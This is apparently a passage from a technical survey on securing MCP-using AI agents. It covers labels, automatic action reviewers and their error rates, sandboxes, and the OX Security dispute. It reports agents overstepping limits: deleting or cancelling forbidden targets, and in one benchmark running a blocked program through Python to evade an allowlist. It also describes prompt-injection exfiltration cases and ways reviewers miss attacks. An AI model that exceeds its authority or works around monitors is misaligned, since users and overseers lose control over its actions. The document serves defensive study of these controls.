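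Labels on results also don't protect against tool poisoning. FIDES and Prudentia assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the planner reads those descriptions before it hides anything. A host that uses either system still has to pin and review the descriptions. GAAP doesn't assume this, so a poisoned description can't make it disclose data without permission, but the description can still mislead the agent in other ways.

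### Harm through text that people read

Like narrow tokens and Progent's rules, labels can't keep a false statement out of the employee's summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that causes the agent to write an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted, but the agent could then never summarise an outsider's text.

A plan can also pass a bad value into an action. In one of GAAP's tests, the agent had to find an e-mail about resetting a password. The quarantined model chose a message from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. An agent that reads data as it goes might have noticed the odd sender, so hiding data from the planner can lead to mistakes even when nobody attacks.

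Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users where data came from, using labels that an attacker can't alter. The host could mark the employee's summary as based on public submissions and link each statement to the issue it came from. The reader would then know which statements to check before acting on them, though the summary could still be false.

### When the next step depends on a stranger's text

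Tasks of this kind make up 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in AgentDojo, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

If the possible next steps are few and known, the agent needs only a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list, and an attacker can at most make it choose the wrong item. If the text itself has to determine the steps, someone must vouch for the text or approve the actions.

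Suppose the employee asks the agent to answer each issue using the company's documents. A reply based on an issue and a staff-only document breaks both rules, so the host would have to ask about all 40 replies. The company can avoid most of these questions by deciding in advance which documents the public may see. If it labels its help pages as readable by everyone and the agent uses only those, the replies satisfy the reader rule. Under the version of the rules where sending data has to satisfy only one of them, the agent can post all 40 replies without the host asking. A planted issue could still produce a foolish reply, but the reply couldn't contain anything from a staff-only document.

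## Can a model approve calls in the user's place?

Scopes, permission rules and labels can't settle every call. When the employee asks the agent to answer 40 issues, helpful replies have to be distinguished from ones that reveal a company secret. An automatic reviewer can do this without interrupting anyone, because a model can evaluate the meaning of a request and the content of a reply. It can also make mistakes, so its value depends on how often it makes them and on which calls.

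### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic published the design of auto mode in March 2026. The reviewer handles only part of the agent's work.

1. The host first applies the user's permission rules. It ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would keep the most dangerous commands away from the reviewer.
2. The host then allows calls that only read, along with most edits to files in the project folder. Reviewing every edit would slow down routine work, and developers can inspect and reverse edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
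3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. When a call returns a result, a separate scanner checks it for prompt injection before the agent reads it. If the scanner finds something suspicious, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning that reminds the agent of what the user asked for.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes the results because hostile text usually arrives there, and the reviewer can't follow instructions it never reads. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer caught less overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than in the chosen setup, but it blocked actions that users had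 plainly requested.

If the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, a reviewer that can't see the results can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

The review has two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so Anthropic seldom has to run the slower one.

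The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or bypassing another person's review. It should also treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a whole batch of them. According to Anthropic's documentation for the current version, a user must name the specific danger to lift a block, such as the branch that the agent may overwrite. A user can also forbid something in conversation ("don't push"), but the restriction is lost if the host later drops that message to shorten the conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

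After a block, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the host goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended a run at this limit if there was no user to ask, as in an overnight run. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working and only the blocked action doesn't run. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets a hijacked agent keep trying, and each new attempt is another chance for the reviewer to wrongly approve a call.

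In the employee's summary task, the reviewer would see a request for a private document about open issues, followed by a call that posts a public reply. The mismatch is easy to detect without reading the planted issue. If the employee had asked for answers to all 40 issues, every reply would match the request. The reviewer would have to detect that one reply contained private text without having seen the document it came from.

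### What the March 2026 error rates mean

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of calls. The harmless calls came from its employees' work. The overreaching calls came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The data thefts were synthetic.

| Measure | Number of cases | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
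| Real overreach missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through many dangerous calls that the fast stage had caught. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

The effect on a user depends on the share of calls that are dangerous. If that share is *d*, then out of 1,000 reviewed calls the reviewer should miss about 1,000 × *d* × 0.17 dangerous ones and block about 1,000 × (1 − *d*) × 0.004 harmless ones.

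| Dangerous calls in 1,000 | Expected misses | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 92% |

If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, most blocks are false alarms, and a user who sees several false alarms may start to override the reviewer by habit. At that rate, a company whose agents make 1,000 reviewed calls a day would still expect the reviewer to miss about five dangerous calls a month.

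The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the expected number of misses in the row with ten dangerous calls could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3. The other two rates are much less uncertain, at about 0.3% to 0.5% for harmless calls and 4% to 7% for synthetic theft.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic also used the overreach cases to tune the fast stage and to compare designs, so the result may overstate how well the chosen design performs. The collection can't include overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to notice.

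### Later tests, and who ran them

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the reviewer at first missed 12% of them. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate then fell to 7%.

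That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. A separate set that Apollo kept to itself gives better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't a rate for ordinary use.

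Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms the collaboration but gives no miss rates, and neither company says who paid for it. Apollo also lists design questions that the exercise left open. One is whether a reviewer should block a risky change when the agent makes it or wait until the agent publishes it. Blocking it early may stop harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to step in.

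In a different test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. An attack counted as successful if it caused an irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent | Successful attacks with checks off | Successful attacks with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
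| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the test gives little information about Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic nevertheless presents the zero as a result for auto mode. The drop for Codex is much larger, but turning the checks off in Codex also removes its sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop.

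Repeating a scenario ten times provides less evidence than trying ten different attacks. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser product. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

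Of the three results, only the comparison of flagged sessions comes from ordinary use. Serious unrequested harm was less than half as common with auto mode as with manual approval, and harm was less common with auto mode at every level of severity. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and used a model as the grader.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a separate model call makes this decision. Training the main agent to finish tasks pushes it to treat refusals as obstacles, whereas the reviewer only decides whether an action should run.

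In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three.

OpenAI's documentation describes a reviewer that sees more than Anthropic's does. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the current turn. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

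An MCP call reaches this reviewer only if it requires approval. That depends on the user's settings for the tool or on the tool's annotations, which a malicious server can falsify.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of those extra misses to actions that weren't serious enough to block, and report that researchers often agreed. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real dangerous cases, but we can't conclude from the 90.3% that OpenAI's is better, because OpenAI's dangerous cases were synthetic.

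### When the request doesn't state the limits

Both companies' tests contain many actions that are clearly dangerous. But ordinary requests are often vague, and an action may be wrong only because of whose file or job it affects. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, which tests such cases without an attacker. It contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Each request has a fixed list of permitted targets, with forbidden ones close by, such as a colleague's job under the same ticket number.

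The researchers ran the requests in Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. The agent attempted 142 changes to forbidden targets, and 115 of them (81.0%) went ahead. Fifty-one of these were edits to files in the project folder, so the reviewer did not check them. The reviewer checked the other 91 attempts and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted changes it checked (31.9%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

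Claude Opus graded the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing the 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the benchmark to be ambiguous.

A follow-up suggests that much of the problem comes from requests that don't state their limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. But for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the limit they violated appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had each reviewer judge the recorded actions again.

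| Reviewer | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Forbidden actions missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers could not enforce limits they had not been given, but this only partly excuses their errors. According to Anthropic's design post, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match, auto mode blocks the call because the user may have meant a different job. A reviewer that always blocked such guesses would have stopped many of the forbidden actions without being given the exact limits, but it would also have blocked more permitted ones.

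Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When the researchers repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs produced a forbidden action. But they took the sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. Getting such sentences from users may be hard, since Yan's volunteers mostly wrote rules that said "ask".

#### Would a stronger model or more information help?

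Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models are better at recognising risk and what the user wants. Yang and colleagues found no consistent gain from stronger models. In Codex, a stronger model missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, while the usual one missed 77. Qwen Code's result barely changed. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the host treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23. The two findings are compatible if a stronger model makes better use of the facts it has but can't supply a limit it hasn't been given.

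Once the request stated the limits, seeing the tools' results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% in a common test with nine models. The effect was largest for jobs cancelled by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because only an earlier result showed who owned the job. Anthropic gave up this benefit when it hid results from its reviewer. But Yang and colleagues put no hostile text into the results, so they did not measure the danger of showing them. A host might get most of the benefit by passing on only a few facts from a trusted source, such as a job's owner. Claude Code already does something similar. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the host itself checks whether there are any and tells the reviewer.

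More information doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't act on it. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect looked small or reversible. The user may disagree with that assessment, for example if the agent has cancelled a colleague's job.

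### From an option to the default

In March 2026, developers had to turn auto mode on with a command, according to Anthropic's launch post. By November, it was the usual starting mode in Claude Code. When Anthropic began this change in August, it also stopped charging subscribers for the computing the reviewer used, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

OpenAI has been more cautious with its customers. Its documentation from May lists the user as the default reviewer in Codex, with Auto-review as an alternative. In September, OpenAI still advised people to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users had to turn on automatic review in the settings. Inside OpenAI, however, Auto-review already accounted for most of the text that Codex processed in the desktop app in April. Qwen Code also has an automatic mode, so the method has spread across the industry faster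 than companies have made it the default.

### How far should users trust it?

The best argument for automatic review is that it compares well with users' own decisions. Anthropic's reviewer blocked most of the dangerous commands that paid testers approved, regardless of session length. Automatic review also makes unattended work practical. *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default (Vorwerck, 2026). Without that convenience, many users would turn the checks off altogether. OpenAI investigated reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files and found that this happened most often when the model had full access without a sandbox or Auto-review, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux that Willison (2026) quotes.

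The number of blocks is weak evidence that the reviewer is useful unless somebody checks what it blocked. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the reviewer works. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

Willison objects to automatic review because a defence built on a model is non-deterministic, and trusts a sandbox with fixed limits much more. In Yang's data, for example, Claude Code's usual reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users that their reviewers don't guarantee safety. OpenAI adds that its reviewer isn't a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look ordinary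 or act inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

Users also have trouble checking the reviewer's work. In most Claude Code sessions, users see which rule a blocked call broke but get no written explanation. They can print Claude Code's default rules, and OpenAI publishes its policy and code, but rules in ordinary language don't determine how a model will apply them. A new version may also behave differently, so a company can't rely indefinitely on earlier tests.

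The agent and the reviewer may also share weaknesses. In Yang's tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer, and Claude Code used two models from the same company. If the agent and reviewer both take "clean up the old jobs" to include a colleague's jobs, the review won't catch the mistake. Hiding tool results from the reviewer removes one shared weakness, because an instruction planted in those results can mislead the agent without reaching the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer reads some of the same results as the agent, so hostile text can reach both. A reviewer from another company might make different mistakes, but it would still lack any limits the user never stated.

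Several of Vorwerck's customers don't leave their most sensitive actions to the reviewer. Engineers at the robotics company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, and an engineer at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. One of Gusto's engineers returns to checking each call by hand when working on live systems. The employee's company could deny the reply tool during the summary task, so that the reviewer never has to judge a public reply.

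## What does isolating tools and servers add?

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, whatever led the agent to act. Unlike an automatic reviewer, it can therefore block a harmful call without recognising that the call is harmful.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like a routine task but also told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the real user, so a reviewer comparing the action with the request would have found that they matched. A limit on network access would still have blocked the connection.

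### Why limit both files and the network?

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for the commands that Claude Code runs. The operating system lets commands change files only in the working folder and reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list and prompts the user about new ones. Both limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, so an agent can't avoid them by hiding a command in a file.

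Each limit depends on the other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. Without the file limit, it could alter a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and that program could open a connection the sandbox would have blocked. Claude Code's sandbox generally lets commands read files outside the working folder, so it relies mainly on the network limit to prevent data theft.

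Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is safer still. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's credentials for the code repository. A proxy checks that the agent is sending changes only to the branch the user configured, then adds the real credentials.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Most actions in OpenAI's Codex example also stayed inside the sandbox. Neither result measures how many attacks a sandbox stops. The remaining prompts include requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, so a user who approves them out of habit can still let data out. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring, and offers automatic review as a lower-maintenance option.

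### Commands, local servers and remote servers

A sandbox around an agent's commands doesn't necessarily contain the MCP servers the agent uses. Anthropic isolates commands in three ways, depending partly on how well it expects users to judge the commands.

| Product | Where commands run | What a hijacked command could damage | Does the user have to understand commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat application | A temporary container on Anthropic's machines | Files from that session | No |
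| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | The working folder | Yes, when a command needs to leave the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared | No |

A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, gives Cowork a stronger boundary than Claude Code's sandbox. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox can let a command run without restrictions if an injected prompt or a tired user causes it to. However, when Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine and kept the commands inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect its logs afterwards, but this doesn't let them monitor it live.

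A local MCP server is a separate program that the client starts, often with the user's rights. The two exchange messages over stdio, the standard channels programs use to pass text to each other. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that this transport "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants limits has to add them. AgentBound adds limits through its manifests, and developers can also run servers inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox software.

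In Cowork, by contrast, Anthropic moved local servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit. A Cowork user's commands may therefore be carefully isolated while a local server has access to much more.

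The user's company can't put a sandbox around a remote server, so it can only limit what the agent sends and what the access token permits. Anthropic recommends trying an unfamiliar server with fake data first, though the server's operator can change it after the trial.

An approved address can later get a new owner. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that the company OX Security examined 5,095 hostnames from three public registries. More than 2% no longer led to a server, and some of these names were for sale. Whoever buys one can impersonate the old server, and the agent will be allowed to connect if the name is still on the network's list of approved addresses.

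### The dispute over starting local servers

To start each local server, the client runs a command from the user's configuration. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a critical flaw in MCP's official software kits. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *AI Autopsy*, the kit returns an error if the command doesn't start an MCP server, but only after the command has run. An attacker who can change the configuration can therefore run commands on the machine.

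OX Security found several ways for outsiders to do this. Some AI frameworks had web pages where anyone could enter a configuration, and planted text could make some coding editors change their own configurations. In one editor, Windsurf, the attack needed no action from the user. The researchers also submitted a harmless test server to 11 public registries, and nine accepted it without a security review.

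Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the argument for that position is that the transport exists to start local programs, and anyone who can edit the configuration is supposed to have the right to run programs on that machine. On this argument, restricting the commands would either break the transport or move the danger into the program it starts. bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that LangChain and Microsoft also said the behaviour was by design.

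OX Security argues that a single change in the official kits would protect every project built on them, whereas Anthropic's approach relies on each developer to keep untrusted text out of the configuration. OX Security suggests that the kits accept only commands on a permitted list, or start only servers described in a manifest.

Checking for a real server first would not solve the problem, because a client can find out whether a program supports MCP only by starting it, and a malicious program can support MCP too. Lists of permitted commands may not be reliable either, since OX Security's own researchers bypassed the ones in two products, Flowise and Upsonic. But Anthropic's argument assumes that only authorised people write the configuration, and that assumption fails if an agent that reads strangers' text can edit the configuration. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster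 University, told Muncaster that the flaw looks more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol. He also expects mistakes to persist for years, because developers have to fix the problem in thousands of places.

For an unattended agent, the host can avoid much of this danger by storing the configuration where the agent can't change it and requiring a person to approve each new server before anything runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In one, a downloaded project's settings could start a program before Claude Code showed the prompt to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's response.

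#### How many servers, and what has changed?

The widely reported figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimate. According to VentureBeat, the researchers extrapolated it from about 7,000 servers they found on public internet addresses with the transport active. They confirmed that they could run commands on six live commercial platforms. An attacker also needs a way to change the configuration, so the 7,000 are not all confirmed break-ins. The figure of 150 million is a count of software downloads, many of which can come from one user or automated system.

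Most of the changes since then have come from individual products. Three of the ten products in OX Security's April list had patches. Anthropic had added a warning about the transport to its security guidance in January, nine days after OX Security first contacted it. As of May 1, however, VentureBeat had reported no change to the protocol itself. The MCP project's policy now states that the kits don't protect a client and a local server from each other. In late September, Muncaster still described the fixes as work for the affected projects.

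OX Security reported another problem that month. In a test of Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old model, a malicious server asked for a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a file of secrets without another approval prompt. Anthropic replied that this is how the setting works, and that a model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. A file restriction that blocked access to the secrets could have stopped the theft despite the careless approval.

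### What do these limits cost in completed work?

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured in October 2026 how well security settings protected against attacks and how much legitimate work was lost. The researchers gave 23 programming tasks to six coding hosts, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and planted attacks in material the agents would encounter. Each host ran each task ten times with a security setting on and, where possible, ten times with it off. Fixed checks recorded which parts of the legitimate task the agent completed and which harmful effects occurred.

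The table gives results for seven of the nine settings tested, averaged over the hosts that could run both ways.

| Setting | Harmful effects, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
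| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |

Network isolation stopped nearly all the harm, but agents passed 162 fewer task checks. All but one of those checks were for steps that needed the network, and work on local code was barely affected. In one task, installing a required software package also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the network prevented both the installation and the leak. Allowing access only to the package source might have let the installation run while still blocking the leak, if the attacker used a different address.

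The result for file limits averages across hosts that differed widely. Harmful effects fell from 40 of 40 checks to none in Codex, where the setting is the sandbox itself, but stayed at 39 of 40 in Claude Code. A company therefore has to test whether a setting protects files in its own host, rather than assume so from the setting's name.

Some agents also found other ways to perform a forbidden action. Qwen Code's list of permitted commands blocked a harmful program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. The legitimate task didn't need that program. Forbidding dangerous commands raised task scores, partly because agents no longer copied secret keys into reports that weren't supposed to contain them.

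The rows don't show which setting is best, because each setting was tested on different tasks, and network isolation was tested on only two tasks. All the agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, and the planted attacks might succeed less often against a more resistant model. When automatic approval was off, another model answered the permission requests, so the first row doesn't measure how well people review calls. Harmful effects ranged from none in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex, even though every host used the same reviewing model. The hosts probably differed in which actions they sent for review.

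Many users may not have these protections switched on. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten mechanisms in 40 hosts and confirmed that a mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 possible pairs of host and mechanism. In 109 of those 205, the user has to turn the mechanism on.

### When the attacker uses a permitted connection

Suppose the company sandboxes the agent's commands and also isolates the agent's two MCP servers, which run locally in this example. The planted issue then leads the agent to try several actions.

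| Attempt | Commands sandboxed | Local servers isolated as well |
|---|---|---|
| A command uploads a file to an unknown website | Blocked | Blocked |
| The document server copies files to an outsider | Not affected | Blocked |
| The tracker server contacts an internal machine | Not affected | Blocked |
| The agent posts private text on the tracker | Not affected | Not affected |
| The agent overwrites the release plan | Not affected | Not affected |

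The agent reads the private text through the document server and posts it through the tracker server, without running a command. Each server contacts only the service it needs. A network limit that blocked the tracker would also stop the agent from reading the issues. The company has to remove the reply tool or issue a token without the reply scope instead.

Cowork had the same weakness. Its network list permitted Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude, because the product couldn't work without it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) reports PromptArmor's finding that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly and the data had still been exfiltrated. The proxy checked where the files were going but not whose account would receive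 them.

Anthropic now uses a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session's own token, so requests with an attacker's key fail. Its engineers concluded that allowing access to an address also allows use of every function available there. The fix worked because the account used showed whether an upload was legitimate or a theft. It would not work in the tracker example, where the helpful reply and the leak go to the same place from the same account and differ only in their text.

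### Undo and checkpoints

An agent that can't do irreversible damage needs less supervision. One way to make damage reversible is to keep a checkpoint, a saved copy of files or other data from before the agent acted. Version control gives programmers something similar, so a developer can judge all the edits together at the end instead of approving them one by one.

The saved copies need protection from the agent. In one task used by Zhu and colleagues, the planted material was meant to make the agent run a program that deleted recovery snapshots. A sandbox can prevent this if the copies are stored outside it. Cowork offers a mode in which Claude can read and write files in a shared folder but not delete them. This prevents mistaken deletions, though a user may still need an earlier copy if Claude overwrites a file.

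A checkpoint of the user's computer doesn't cover changes that an agent makes through a remote server. If the agent overwrites the release plan, the company can restore it only if the document service keeps earlier versions and the agent can't delete them. Somebody also has to notice the damage while those versions still exist, and a change to a single date may go unnoticed for a long time.

The company can make such changes easier to catch by having the agent write to a draft that a person publishes. The cloud version of Claude Code allows something similar for code, because its proxy lets the agent change only the configured branch. If that is a separate branch, the main code doesn't change until someone accepts the agent's work. For the employee's summary, one review of the draft could replace a prompt for every write. Replies on the public tracker would still need a check before they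 go out, because the company can't take back a leaked secret.

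## Which checks belong in the protocol, the server, the client or a gateway?

To stop a leak through a public reply, a program must have enough information to recognise the leak and be able to block the call. In the tracker example, each server receives only its own calls. The host handles the employee's request, the private text and the reply, so it has the best chance of detecting the mismatch, but it can't monitor what either server's code does after a call arrives.

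A gateway is a program between clients and servers that inspects, logs or blocks tool calls. If the company routes both connections through one gateway, the gateway can detect that an agent read a private document and then posted a reply. It usually doesn't have access to the employee's request, so it often can't determine whether the reply was legitimate. Its main advantage is that the company controls it and can apply one rule to every host that employees use.

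In GitHub's own automated workflows, according to Kearns (2026) in *MCP in production*, the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions makes changes, and a list in the gateway determines which tools an agent can see. A short list helps even without an attack. In one GitHub workflow that only had to scan local file changes, the agent called a repository search tool 342 times in a single run, 58% of all its tool calls.

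### Where existing defences sit

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by who should stop them. It assigns each attack a primary layer, the earliest point where someone has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if the first fails. For a tool that turns malicious after approval, the primary layer is the registry and the secondary layer is the host. The registry can inspect only what the tool's developer submits, whereas the host is present when the behaviour changes.

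The researchers then judged which attacks each of 13 defences could address. Averaging their summary figures over the 13 gives this picture.

| Layer | Average share of attacks covered | Best single defence |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 26% | 100% |
| Server | 24% | 50% |
| Model | 16% | 44% |
| Host | 14% | 38% |
| Client | 12% | 36% |
| Network connection | 8% | 50% |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers often put defences where tools are easy to inspect rather than where someone has the authority to stop an attack. The low figures for the host support this, since the host is the last program that can stop a call before it is sent.

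The exact percentages deserve little weight. They show what a defence could do, not how often it succeeded in tests. The network layer contains only four attacks, so covering one more adds 25 percentage points. The paper also contradicts itself about the registry. Its abstract calls the supply chain a persistent gap, but a later passage lists the registry among the best-protected layers. The 100% figure is for a product called ToolHive, yet the paper's detailed list shows it covering none of the six registry attacks.

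According to the same list, none of the 13 defences covers control-flow hijacking, in which planted text diverts an agent from its intended series of calls, as in the tracker example. But the 13 are all MCP security products. Progent, CaMeL and FIDES, which the survey didn't include, all address this problem by checking calls before they leave the host.

### What changed when MCP dropped sessions

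The July 2026 revision changed who is responsible for several checks. Under the previous revision, a client and a remote server first exchanged messages to set up a connection. The server could then issue a session identifier for the client to attach to every later request. A shop's server could use this to keep track of a customer's basket. Now each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

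*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argues that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one for as long as they ran, and web clients typically opened one per page load. This inconsistency was also a security problem. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that if a server developer guessed wrong about what a session was, two conversations could share stored information, and instructions from one could influence the other.

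Few servers depended on sessions. In Alexander's survey of 1,000 open-source servers, which a language model classified, 90% never referred to the session identifier and 2.5% used it to store application data. Servers that need to remember something now return a handle (an identifier such as a basket number), which the model includes in later calls.

The redesign removes some risks and gives developers new duties.

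| Change | Risk it reduces | What developers must now do |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol session | Theft of a session identifier | Check who owns each handle, and make handles expire |
| Servers can ask questions only while handling a call | Questions that appear without any request from the user or agent | Protect the saved state of a paused call |
| Tool lists no longer depend on the connection or earlier calls | Tools that appear partway through a task | Mark lists meant for one user so that shared caches don't pass them on |
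| Requests name the tool in a header | Gateways that can't tell which tool a call uses | Check that the header matches the message, and keep secrets out of headers |

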